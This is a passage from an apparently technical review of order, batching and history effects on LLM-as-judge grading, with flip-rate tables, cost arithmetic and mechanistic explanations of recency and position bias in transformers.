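| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% | 3.8% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
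| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 4.3% |

New batches changed 11–22% of decisions in the small models and 6–15% in the larger ones. In every case, this was at least 1.95 times as many decisions as a trivial change altered, with the lowest ratio for GLM-4-9B on science answers. The larger models were only somewhat more stable, and Qwen3-32B was almost as unstable on harm as Qwen3-8B.

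Accuracy hardly registered any of this. Xie and Alanwar measured it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Between single grading and batches, it changed by −0.033 to +0.010 in the five small models. The reason is simple arithmetic. If $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the shares of wrong decisions in two sets of batches, and $e_{AB}$ is the share of items that are wrong in both, then

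$$\text{flip rate}=e_A+e_B-2e_{AB}.$$

Two gradings that are each wrong on 20% of items can differ on none of the items or on 40% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. A school that checks only the error rate can't tell how much the gradings differ.

Batching also changed how strictly some models graded. Qwen3-4B marked 43% of the science answers correct when it graded them one at a time and 34% when it graded them in batches. For Qwen3-14B, the share rose from 36% to 44% with batching.

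The star ratings were much more stable. New batches changed the written rating of 16–21% of reviews, but only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about whether the rating was four stars or more. The customer's opinion is obvious in most reviews, and the models were seldom unsure about them. On the other two tasks, items that a model was unsure about when it graded them alone changed 14–38% of the time. Essays near a grade boundary are probably more like those items than like restaurant reviews.

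### Order, slot and membership

An answer that moves to a new random batch gets different neighbours, in a different order, and a different position. Xie and Alanwar call these membership, order and slot, and they changed them in four combinations. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the science answers:

| What changed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 8.0% |
| Order and slot | 12.0% |
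| Order and membership | 12.2% |
| Order, slot and membership | 13.5% |

When order and slot already vary, changing the membership too raises the flip rate from 12.0% to 13.5%, and this 1.5-point increase accounts for 11% of all flips. When order and membership already vary, changing the slot too adds 1.3 points, or about a tenth of all flips. The remaining four fifths come from the order and from combinations of slot and membership, such as a neighbour that matters only when it comes before the answer.

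The first row understates the effect of order, because the researchers measured it at only five positions, including the unusually stable first one. After they corrected for this, reordering the same 25 answers accounted for 69% of the flips in this model and for 62–80% across the five small models and two ambiguous tasks.

Reordering an answer's neighbours changed 4.0% of decisions when the answer was in the first slot and 9.9–11.8% at the other four positions. All 25 texts come before the first grade, so the model grades the first answer with all its neighbours' texts in the context but no earlier grades. The lower rate in the first slot suggests that earlier grades contribute to the order effect.

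### Why small score shifts change many decisions

A decision flips only if the item's score moves by more than its distance from the cut-off. Doubling the typical shift therefore roughly doubles the number of items whose decisions could flip. However, researchers usually report the influence of context as a share of variance, and doubling the shift quadruples the variance due to context.

Suppose that scores follow a bell curve, that the cut-off is at the median, and that the context contributes a share $D$ of the variance. Scores from two independent contexts then have a correlation of $1-D$, and the two decisions differ with probability

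$$\frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi}\approx\frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\quad\text{for small }D.$$

Even if the context contributes only 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions flip, and 14.4% flip if it contributes 10%. A tenfold increase in that share therefore gives about three times as many flips. The loss in AUROC, by contrast, is proportional to $D$ itself when $D$ is small, which is another reason accuracy is a weak test. Xie and Alanwar estimated that $D$ is between 0.06 and 0.24 for the small models on harm and science answers.

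The model is an approximation that assumes context matters equally for every item. In further tests, slightly more items were unstable than it predicted. Once fitted to the same runs, it still predicted how many flips remain after repeated grading to within one percentage point of the measured rate.

### Fifty student reports in two orders

In a conversation, the model receives the texts one at a time and grades each before it gets the next. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested this with Grok-4.1-Fast on 50 reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. Grok graded each report independently, then graded all 50 with the full history of earlier reports and grades, in alphabetical order by file name and again in reverse order. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

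They compared the versions with two statistics. The intraclass correlation measures how well two sets of grades agree on the students' relative standing. It ignores any uniform shift between the sets, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. The Wilcoxon test checks whether one set of grades tends to be higher than the other.

| Comparison | Intraclass correlation | p-value for a difference in level |
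|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical and reverse order | 0.532 | 0.151 |
| Alphabetical order and independent | 0.374 | below 0.001 |
| Reverse order and independent | 0.511 | below 0.001 |

When Grok graded all 180 reports from the course independently, any two single runs had a correlation of at least 0.67. Averages of three runs should agree even better, so the history clearly disturbed the rankings. It also changed the overall level of the grades, but Zhou and colleagues don't report whether Grok's grades rose or fell.

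The overall level of scores didn't differ significantly between the two orders, but this is weak evidence that order is harmless. File names are unrelated to quality, so there was no reason to expect stricter grading overall in either order. Large changes in individual students' scores can also cancel out in such a test, and the correlation of 0.532 suggests that they did.

The evidence that independent grading agrees better with humans is weaker. Zhou and colleagues measured what share of the reports with low human grades fell in the lowest 20% of Grok's ranking. The share was 41.67% with independent grading, 33.33% with alphabetical order and 25.00% with reverse order. All their hit rates are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that there were 12 low-graded reports and that Grok found five, four and three of them. A difference of one or two reports could easily be due to chance. In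 the lowest 40% of the ranking, independent grading and reverse order each found six.

### Earlier verdicts and neighbouring texts

An answer's grade in a batch could change because of the verdicts the model has already written or because of the texts next to the answer. Xie and Alanwar separated these two causes by stopping a model just before it graded a chosen item, editing the context, and recomputing the probabilities of the possible grades. They tested 200 items per task, each in the middle of a batch and at the end.

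Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of decisions, replacing only the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%, and replacing both changed 9–22%, so the two effects don't simply add up. The models were often less certain when the texts and verdicts didn't match, which may explain some of the changes when only one was replaced.

Xie and Alanwar don't report whether later verdicts move toward earlier ones or away from them, but some of their more extreme edits, which set all the earlier verdicts to the lowest level or all to the highest, allow an inference. If later verdicts move toward earlier ones, setting the earlier ones to the lowest level can only turn positive decisions (harmful, or correct) into negative ones, so the share of decisions that change can't exceed the share that were positive before. If later verdicts move away, the share that change after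 the same edit can't exceed the share that were negative.

| Model and task | Positive in batches | Negative in batches | Changed by lowest verdicts | Changed by highest verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, harm | 60% | 40% | 62% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, harm | 31% | 69% | 25% | 54% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, harm | 43% | 57% | 32% | 50% |
| GLM-4-9B, harm | 48% | 52% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, science answers | 34% | 66% | 31% | 38% |
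| Gemma-4-E4B, science answers | 48% | 52% | 24% | 14% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, science answers | 59% | 41% | 60% | 20% |
| GLM-4-9B, science answers | 41% | 59% | 44% | 53% |

For Qwen3-4B on harm, the lowest verdicts changed 62% of decisions, but only about 40% had been negative, so repulsion can't explain the result. Attraction fits all eight rows to within five points, a difference that can easily arise between the 200 edited items and the full 2,000. However, no model would naturally give two dozen mixed texts the same extreme verdict, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to ordinary batches.

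An earlier grade also seems to have little influence on the next one unless the graded text appears with it. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the text of each neighbouring answer with a dash, 26% of Granite's decisions on science answers changed. The figure was still 26% when they also set all the earlier verdicts to the lowest level, whereas the same verdicts beside real texts had changed 60% of decisions. The other models showed much the same pattern.

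Other texts in a model's context can affect its decisions even when the context contains no earlier verdicts. An earlier study tested a commercial model on two public test sets of offensive and toxic language in Chinese. The model scores each comment separately, with the whole batch in its context. Batches of 16 changed 9–11% of its decisions, while under 2% changed between two runs of identical batches.

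### Conversations with a one-sided history

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested how a long run of similar verdicts affects a model's next verdict. Twelve models judged whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers. The answers were about 90% "no" in some histories, about 90% "yes" in others, and balanced in the rest. Temkit wrote the histories and kept their answers correct.

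The bias score measures how much a history changes the probability of a particular answer, compared with no history. That answer is "yes" for histories of mostly "yes" answers and "no" for the other two kinds of history.

| History | Average bias score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "No" became 11.3 points less likely |
| Balanced | −0.101 | "No" became 10.1 points less likely |
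| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became 5.3 points more likely |

The negative scores mean a shift towards "yes" by the paper's own formula, although the abstract and much of the discussion describe them as a shift towards "no". The paper's examples are consistent with the formula. After ten turns of mostly "no", GPT-4.1 Nano went from ten refusals out of ten to ten approvals on comments such as an angry request for a refund. The token probabilities on code reviews are also consistent with it, as "yes" became more likely after both one-sided histories in both models that Temkit tested.

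On this reading, every kind of history made the models more lenient, and a run of refusals did so about twice as much as a run of approvals. The 6-point difference between the two is a contrast effect. chutapp's *AMEL*, the study's code repository, summarises an earlier version of the results as assimilation, but the later paper describes two regimes, in which models moved towards the history when it agreed with the right answer and away from it when it didn't. General leniency would produce both patterns, because two thirds of the test items have "yes" as their right answer and scores on the clearly bad items hardly changed.

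The next table shows each model's bias, averaged over the three kinds of history. Cohen's d is this average divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Average bias score | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.120 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.129 | −0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.094 | −0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.077 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.074 | −0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.060 | −0.18 |
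| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.071 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.038 | −0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.041 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.016 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.032 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.025 | +0.19 |

The figures for Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 30B don't differ significantly from zero. Two of the three histories are scored by counting "no" answers, so a model that becomes more lenient gets a negative average. The table therefore ranks the models by how much a history changed their answers, but it can't show whether a model moved toward earlier verdicts or away from them. The effect was more than twice as large on items where a model's answers varied without a history (d = −0.36) as on items where it always gave the same answer (d = −0.15).

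Longer histories didn't have a larger effect on average. The fitted slope predicts a change of only about 0.2 points between 5 and 50 turns. Temkit didn't test fewer than five turns, so the full effect could appear after a single verdict. Llama 3.2 3B's token probabilities were an exception. Between 5 and 50 turns, the probability of "yes" rose a further 4 points when the history was mostly "no", and 13 points when it was mostly "yes".

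Temkit also ran 50-turn conversations in which five turns had mostly "no" verdicts and the other 45 had balanced verdicts. The five turns came at the start, came at the end, or were spread throughout. The bias scores for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B on code reviews were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, respectively, and Temkit concluded that position doesn't matter. But on the same items, 50 balanced turns produced scores of −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, which average about −0.38. The test is therefore poor evidence against a recency effect, because the five mostly "no" turns may have had no effect in any position.

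When 50 general-knowledge questions replaced the balanced verdicts, the scores shrank to −0.05 and −0.18. A history of judgements therefore matters more than conversation length alone.

### Contrast between neighbouring texts

The clearest contrast effect comes from search engine research, where assessors rate how relevant a passage is to a query. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models lists of passages to score from 0 to 3. Each list began with either irrelevant passages (rated 0 by human assessors) or highly relevant ones (rated 3), and ended with passages rated 2. For each of ten queries, they ran 20 pairs of lists that differed only in their first part.

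The table shows how much lower or higher the second part scored after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. Each figure is the average of the results for the ten individual queries.

| Model | 4 passages, then 4 | 4 passages, then 8 | 8 passages, then 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

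These are large shifts on a scale of 0 to 3. With four passages in each part, GPT-4's average score was 1.67 after irrelevant passages and 1.08 after highly relevant ones, so its scores were closer to the human rating of 2 after the irrelevant passages. Llama 2 70B behaved differently in longer lists. Its small rise in the last column is barely significant (p = 0.049), although the reversal was clear for several individual queries. The direction of the shift also depended on the query. For the query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4 scored the passages higher after highly relevant ones in both versions with four passages in the first part.

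Chen and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the quality of the neighbouring passages or the model's own earlier scores caused the contrast. The two changed together, because a model also gives good passages high scores.

A weaker contrast effect appears between consecutive verdicts. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar patterns.

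Part of this gap would arise even if no verdict influenced another. Suppose 21 of the 30 proposals are good and a judge always recognises them. After a good proposal, 20 of the other 29 are good (69.0%), and after a bad one, 21 of the other 29 are good (72.4%). A fixed list of 30 can produce a gap of at most 3.4 points in this way, which leaves about 3 points for a real contrast effect. The lower end of the interval is only just above 3.4.

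### When scores move towards earlier grades and when they move away

Whether scores move towards or away from earlier grades seems to depend on what changes along with the grade. Scores moved towards the earlier verdicts when Xie and Alanwar changed only those verdicts and kept the texts the same, and towards an invented earlier score when Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges one for the text they were grading. Scores moved away from the grades of neighbouring texts when those texts were better or worse and the model had to grade them too.

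A simple sum can reconcile these results. Suppose that a higher earlier grade raises the next score with weight $w$, while a better neighbouring text lowers it with weight $v$. If the neighbour's grade changes by $\Delta g$ and its quality by $\Delta q$, the next score changes by

$$w\,\Delta g-v\,\Delta q.$$

Editing only the verdicts makes $\Delta q$ zero, so the score follows the grade. In an ordinary batch, the model gives better texts higher grades, so $\Delta g$ and $\Delta q$ are about equal and the change is $(w-v)\,\Delta q$. This is negative if the texts have more weight than the verdicts, as they would have to for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Chen and colleagues' lists. It is close to zero if the two weights are about equal, as perhaps in Llama 2 70B. The sum is only a rough guide, because the effects of texts and verdicts weren't additive in Xie and Alanwar's edits.

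The source of the grades may also matter. In both Yoshida's prompts and Chen and colleagues' lists, a high example combined a better text with a higher grade, but GPT-3.5's scores moved towards the high examples in Yoshida's study and away from the good passages in Chen and colleagues' study. Yoshida's prompt presented expert grades as a guide, which may give them more weight than the model's own grades have in a list. The tasks differ in other ways too, and nobody has yet compared supplied grades with the model's own grades for the same essays.

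A weak answer placed before a mediocre one could raise or lower the mediocre answer's grade. If the model grades both, the few direct tests suggest that a contrast effect is more likely, which would raise the mediocre answer's grade. But if the model grades the weak answer too harshly, that grade may pull the next one down.

### Repeated batches and single grading

One remedy is to grade each batch in several orders and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar measured how much this reduces the flips between two sets of random batches. They found that 71–76% of the flips remained with three orders, 60–69% with five, and 52–60% with nine, which requires nine times as much grading. For Granite on the science answers, nine orders cut the flip rate from 21.9% to 12.4%.

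Reordering keeps the same answers together, so using more orders cannot remove the effect of which answers are graded together. A majority vote is also a crude average because it counts a verdict just over the cut-off as much as a certain one. Even if grouping had no effect, a majority vote over nine orders would leave 42–45% of the flips.

Voting over different random batches also varies which answers are graded together, but it doesn't recover the verdicts from grading each answer alone. One batch disagreed with those verdicts on 16.0% of items on average, and the majority of fifteen batches still disagreed on 12.6%. On the items where the majority and the verdict from grading alone differed, the majority agreed with the human label more often in four of the ten combinations of model and task. The main reason to grade answers one at a time is therefore that a student's grade can't depend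 on other students' answers.

Single grading needn't cost much more. Many providers can store, or cache, the processed beginning of a prompt and charge much less when later prompts begin with the same text. If the shared instructions have $S$ tokens, each answer has $L$, and cached tokens cost a fraction $c$ of the normal price, the input cost per answer is

$$\text{single, cached: } cS+L,\qquad \text{batch of } k\text{, not cached: } \frac{S}{k}+L.$$

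Take 3,000 tokens of instructions and graded examples, answers of 300 tokens, and a cached price of one tenth, the most that Anthropic and OpenAI charge for their current models:

| Method | Input cost per answer, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| Single, not cached | 3,300 |
| Single, cached | 600 |
| Batch of 25, not cached | 420 |
| Batch of 25, cached | 312 |

Caching saves about 94% as much as an uncached batch would. This figure leaves out the model's output and the one-time cost of storing the prefix, and some models cache a prefix only if it is several thousand tokens long. All the shared text also has to come before the answer being graded, so a prompt that begins with the new essay, like Yoshida's, would gain nothing from caching unless the rubric and examples were moved to the front.

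Temkit also recommends fresh sessions, as do Zhou and colleagues. When that costs too much, Temkit advises mixing answers that probably deserve a "yes" with those that probably deserve a "no". The trial supporting this advice is weak because its sorted list ran from good items to bad ones, so even an unbiased judge would have said "no" more often as the list went on.

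## Theory and internal measurements of why the last examples weigh more

The experiments so far compared models' inputs with their outputs. To find out why position matters, researchers have analysed the mathematics of transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and altered the internals of open models. They worked with ordinary text, invented labels and estimation questions, so applying their results to essay grades is an inference.

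### How a transformer reads the examples

A decoder-only transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. In each one, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of each token $j$, which gives a score $s_{ij}$. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the values:

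$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad x_i\;\rightarrow\;x_i+\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}v_j.$$

This operation is called attention. Each layer runs many copies of it in parallel, called attention heads, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final "SCORE:" to compute the logits for the grade.

The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask prevents a token from using anything that comes after it. In the order LMH, the model processes the low essay without access to the other two, the medium essay with access to the low one, and the high essay with access to both. Changing the order therefore changes how the model represents the examples themselves.

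The $x_i$ on the right of the arrow is the residual connection. It carries a token's old vector forward unchanged, and attention only adds to it.

The formula does not include distance unless a position encoding adds it. One encoding, ALiBi, subtracts $m$ times the distance from each score, so every extra token of distance multiplies the unnormalised weight by $e^{-m}$. Llama and Qwen models use rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, but less directly.

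### What the proofs establish about attention

The causal mask by itself favours the beginning of the prompt. In the second layer, a token draws on earlier tokens whose vectors already contain information from the first token, so the first token can influence the end of the prompt through many more routes than a late token can. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the share of every token's context that comes from the first token tends to 1 as layers are added. The theorem covers attention alone, with no residual connections or position encoding, and assumes that the weight matrices stay within fixed bounds.

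Distance decay works against this. With an ALiBi-type penalty, Wu and colleagues showed that the influence of a token $x$ steps back, after $t$ layers, is proportional (up to constant factors) to

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-xm},\qquad\text{with its peak near }x^*=\frac{t}{e^m-1}.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the routes through the layers and grows with distance, while the exponential shrinks. With 32 layers and $m=0.1$, their product peaks about 300 tokens back, which could fall within the last example in an essay prompt. With $m=0.01$, it peaks about 3,200 tokens back, before the start of many such prompts, so the first example would have the advantage. Real models give each head its own $m$, and the constant factors could move the peak, so these numbers illustrate only the direction of the trade-off.

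RoPE's decay within a layer is much gentler. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that the model relies on the slowest rotation, about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, and that queries and keys start out nearly aligned. Here too, more layers shift the balance towards the beginning of the prompt.

Wu and colleagues left one problem open. Their theorem predicts that a very deep model should respond to almost nothing except the first token, and real models don't behave that way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, added the residual connection. They treat each layer as a mixture in which a share $\lambda_t$ of a token's content comes from attention and the rest stays where it was:

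$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}.$$

$I$ leaves every token unchanged, $A^{(t)}$ contains the attention weights, and the product of all the $R^{(t)}$ gives each position's total influence on the final token. They proved that each additional layer moves this influence towards the beginning, while a stronger residual connection or an encoding that favours recent tokens moves it towards the end.

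These results require the attention of later tokens to lie further towards the end of the sequence than that of earlier tokens. The average attention patterns of the RoPE models studied violated this condition in only about 0.4% of comparisons, and by tiny amounts.

For infinitely many layers, they proved that the outcome depends on the sum of all the $\lambda_t$. If the sum is infinite, everything still collapses onto the first token, and if it is finite, later tokens keep some influence. The earlier theorem, under similar assumptions about bounded weights, had made collapse inevitable. The new proof doesn't establish which case applies to a trained model, since real models have a few dozen layers.

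A small calculation illustrates the opposing forces. It uses an invented three-layer model with four positions, one for each of the three examples and one for the score. Attention is either equal over all the positions a token can attend to, or halves with each step back. In versions with a residual connection, each position keeps half of its content at every layer.

| Attention | Residual connection | First example | Second example | Third example | Place for the score |
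|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | No | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Equal | Yes | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Halving | No | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Halving | Yes | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

The third example outweighs the first only in the bottom row. With equal attention, the residual connection mostly preserves the information already at the score's position, which isn't an example. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified model with equal attention and limited mixing, in which influence falls from the first token to the second-last and rises only at the last token.

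The theory doesn't predict recency among examples in general. Models differ in depth, the strength of the distance decay and the residual shares, and the combination can favor either earlier or later examples. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token case that satisfies their conditions and in which the middle token has the most influence.

### Measured influence in trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared their theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They gave the models 256-token passages from three text collections and measured how strongly a tiny change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. The influence profiles were mostly U-shaped, with tokens at the start and end of a passage having more influence than those in the middle.

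A prediction's error is how far the predicted influence would have to move, as a fraction of the passage length, to match the measured profile. The attention-only theory had an average error of 0.62, and a version with a fixed residual share of one half had an error of 0.60. With residual shares measured layer by layer in each model, the error fell to 0.09, so the strength of the residual connection seems to matter a great deal. For RoPE models, though, the prediction also uses average attention patterns from the trained model, so it isn't derived from the architecture alone.

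They also tested the theory by multiplying the output of every attention layer in six models by 0.8 or 1.2, leaving the residual connection unchanged. According to the theory, weaker attention should shift influence from the first tokens to the last ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, a factor of 0.8 lowered the first 26 tokens' share of influence by 1.2 percentage points and raised the last 26 tokens' share by 2.2. The theory had predicted a drop of 1.6 and a rise of 5.3. All 24 changes across the six models went in the predicted direction, although four were too small to distinguish from zero and most were smaller than predicted.

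This is good evidence about ordinary text, but the passages contained no graded examples. In a scoring prompt, the last tenth of the tokens may belong to the new essay, so strong influence from those tokens would not show which example counts most.

### A toy calculation with grades

Suppose that each step back from the end halves an example's weight. This is an illustration and not a measurement of any model. The first, second and third examples then have weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the grades 2, 3 and 4 average

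$$\text{LMH: }\frac{2+2\cdot3+4\cdot4}{7}\approx3.43,\qquad \text{HML: }\frac{4+2\cdot3+4\cdot2}{7}\approx2.57.$$

A judge also reads the new essay. If its own assessment is a 3 with a relative weight of 8, continuing the series 1, 2, 4, the scores become 48/15 = 3.2 and 42/15 = 2.8.

Averaged over the two possible orders of the earlier essays, the rule predicts a difference of 0.33 points between prompts that end on a high-graded essay and prompts with the same mix of grades that end on a low-graded one. This is within the range of 0.27 to 0.38 given by Yoshida's coefficients for the three versions of GPT-3.5.

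But the rule fails a second comparison. It predicts that replacing a low essay with a high one adds 0.53 points in the last position and an average of 0.20 in an earlier one, whereas Yoshida's coefficients gave about 0.3 and roughly zero. For decay alone to explain GPT-3.5's scores, each example would need to have about a tenth of the weight of the next one. The decay was much slower in Zhao and colleagues' test with factual sentences, where the excess copying of the first answer was still about half that of the fourth. Smooth decay with distance is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and something may give the last grade extra weight.

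### Heads that copy earlier labels

One possible explanation is induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. They attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In a scoring prompt, each example's grade follows "SCORE:", so at the last "SCORE:" an induction head would attend to the earlier grades and make the model more likely to repeat them.

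Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that several open models gave the highest probability to the token right after an earlier copy of the current one. Removing the attention heads with the strongest induction behaviour substantially reduced this tendency, but removing random heads didn't have the same effect. This tendency explains why a model might repeat a grade from the prompt, but not why it would choose the latest one.

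Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, studied sentence classification with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar". Intervening in 1% of the attention heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. They propose that these heads compare the last position of the prompt with each label position and copy the labels that match best. Their two corrections based on this account reduced majority label bias by 22% and recency bias by 17%. Most of the recency bias remained, so either the corrections were crude or the account is incomplete.

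The most direct evidence comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, which traced the same kind of task through three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some attention heads write the class of each example sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which the study calls readers, then attend to labels whose sentences belong to the same class as the new sentence and copy those labels.

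In Qwen3-4B, the readers' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first label to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as an otherwise equal first label.

Another 24 heads, the brakes, lower the probability of the most recent label. When the researchers disabled them, the model favoured whichever label came last. Its average margin for the correct label also rose by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 when they disabled 24 random heads. So the model has an internal recency effect that other parts of it largely cancel, which explains why reordering the examples changed its margin on many individual prompts but not on average.

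These effects are concentrated in fewer heads in some models than in others. In SmolLM3-3B, three heads account for most of the order effect. No single brake in Llama 3.2 3B has much influence, but disabling 24 together raised the margin by 1.90 nats. The study measured order effects mainly in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, so the Llama result confirms that brakes exist there but not that they counter recency equally well.

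In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) measured the effect of making one example wrong. Four small open models had to infer a hidden rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. A single example that followed a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and the size of the drop depended partly on the example's position. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, the wrong answer followed the bad example's rule in 81% of cases.

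Jiao and colleagues traced the failures to two groups of attention heads. Heads in the early and middle layers attend too much to certain positions, and heads in the late layers reduce support for the right answer when the prompt contains a bad example. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. In an essay prompt, one wrong grade could do similar harm if it appeared in a position that gets too much attention.

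### What training text may contribute

Architecture only makes some position biases easier to learn. A language model learns to predict the next token, and in most text the nearest sentences are probably the best guide to it. Training would then strengthen attention heads that favour recent material. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks on artificial sequences of eight labelled items followed by one to label. When the item matching the unlabelled one was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured early items more strongly. When the match was always first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worse when the match was in the middle. A network with only the causal mask learned to favour the first item but not the last. Training data can therefore create a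 recency effect if the architecture lets the model represent position. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary text has the same influence on a large model.

Brief fine-tuning may not remove the effect either. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* predicted that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on prompts with many examples, where recency lowers accuracy, would strengthen the brakes. After 400 training steps, disabling the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, about the same as the 1.44 nats after training on prompts with few examples.

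### An ideal Bayesian learner

A useful benchmark is a learner that treats the examples as independent pieces of evidence about one fixed grading standard. Let $\theta$ be that standard, and let $g_i$ be the grade of example text $e_i$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\theta\mid\text{examples})\;\propto\;p(\theta)\prod_{i}p(g_i\mid e_i,\theta).$$

The order of the factors in a product doesn't matter, so LMH and HML lead to the same beliefs about the standard and the same score for the new essay. A consistent difference in scores between the two orders shows that a model isn't this learner.

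Giving recent examples more weight can be rational under other assumptions. If the standard drifts at random from one example to the next, as a tired examiner's might, a Bayesian learner would trust recent grades more. In the simplest model of such drift, over a long series, the learner should give each grade half the weight of the one after it if the variance of the drift at each step is half that of the random error in a grade. A model trained on text in which conditions often change might act as if the standard drifts even in a prompt where it doesn't.

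*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested another requirement, the martingale property. Averaged over the grades that could come next, weighted by the learner's own probabilities for them, its forecast must stay the same. If its forecast is a 40% chance that the next grade is high, and a high grade would raise its forecast for the following one to 60%, then any other grade must lower that forecast to about 27%, because 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.27 is about 0.4.

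Falck and colleagues found violations in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Their tests are from 2024, and newer models may come closer to the benchmark. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* offers one possible reason for the gap. It found no step that resembled fitting a rule to the examples, only the retrieval of labels from similar ones, and nothing about retrieval requires all positions to be weighed equally.

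### Where in the layers a number takes effect

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a stray number, called an anchor, enters Llama 3.1 8B's calculation. They tested ten questions on which the anchor had changed the answer. The method damages the model's input, restores the original internal values at one token and layer, and measures how much of the original answer returns. In the attention modules, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had a strong influence only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is a shallow effect.

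However, the measurement shows only when the anchor's own token stops mattering. By the middle layers, attention may have copied its information to other tokens, where it could still influence the answer. Labels also act later in the models that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examined. The components that read them are in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and in the upper half of Llama 3.2 3B, so a grade in an example may affect the answer by a different route than a stray number does.

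*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* tested two model families at 7–8 billion parameters on 100 estimation questions with nine answer options, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the anchor's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the important connections were mainly in the earlier layers, consistent with Huang and colleagues' result. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were in the middle and later layers. The early-layer effect may therefore be partly specific to Llama.

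Low and high anchors affected the answers through much the same connections. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were shared between the two kinds of anchor. The connections found with low anchors accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well as those found with high anchors did, and vice versa. High anchors still moved the answers further than low ones in three of the four model versions, whereas Yoshida found the reverse for the last essay in GPT-3.5.

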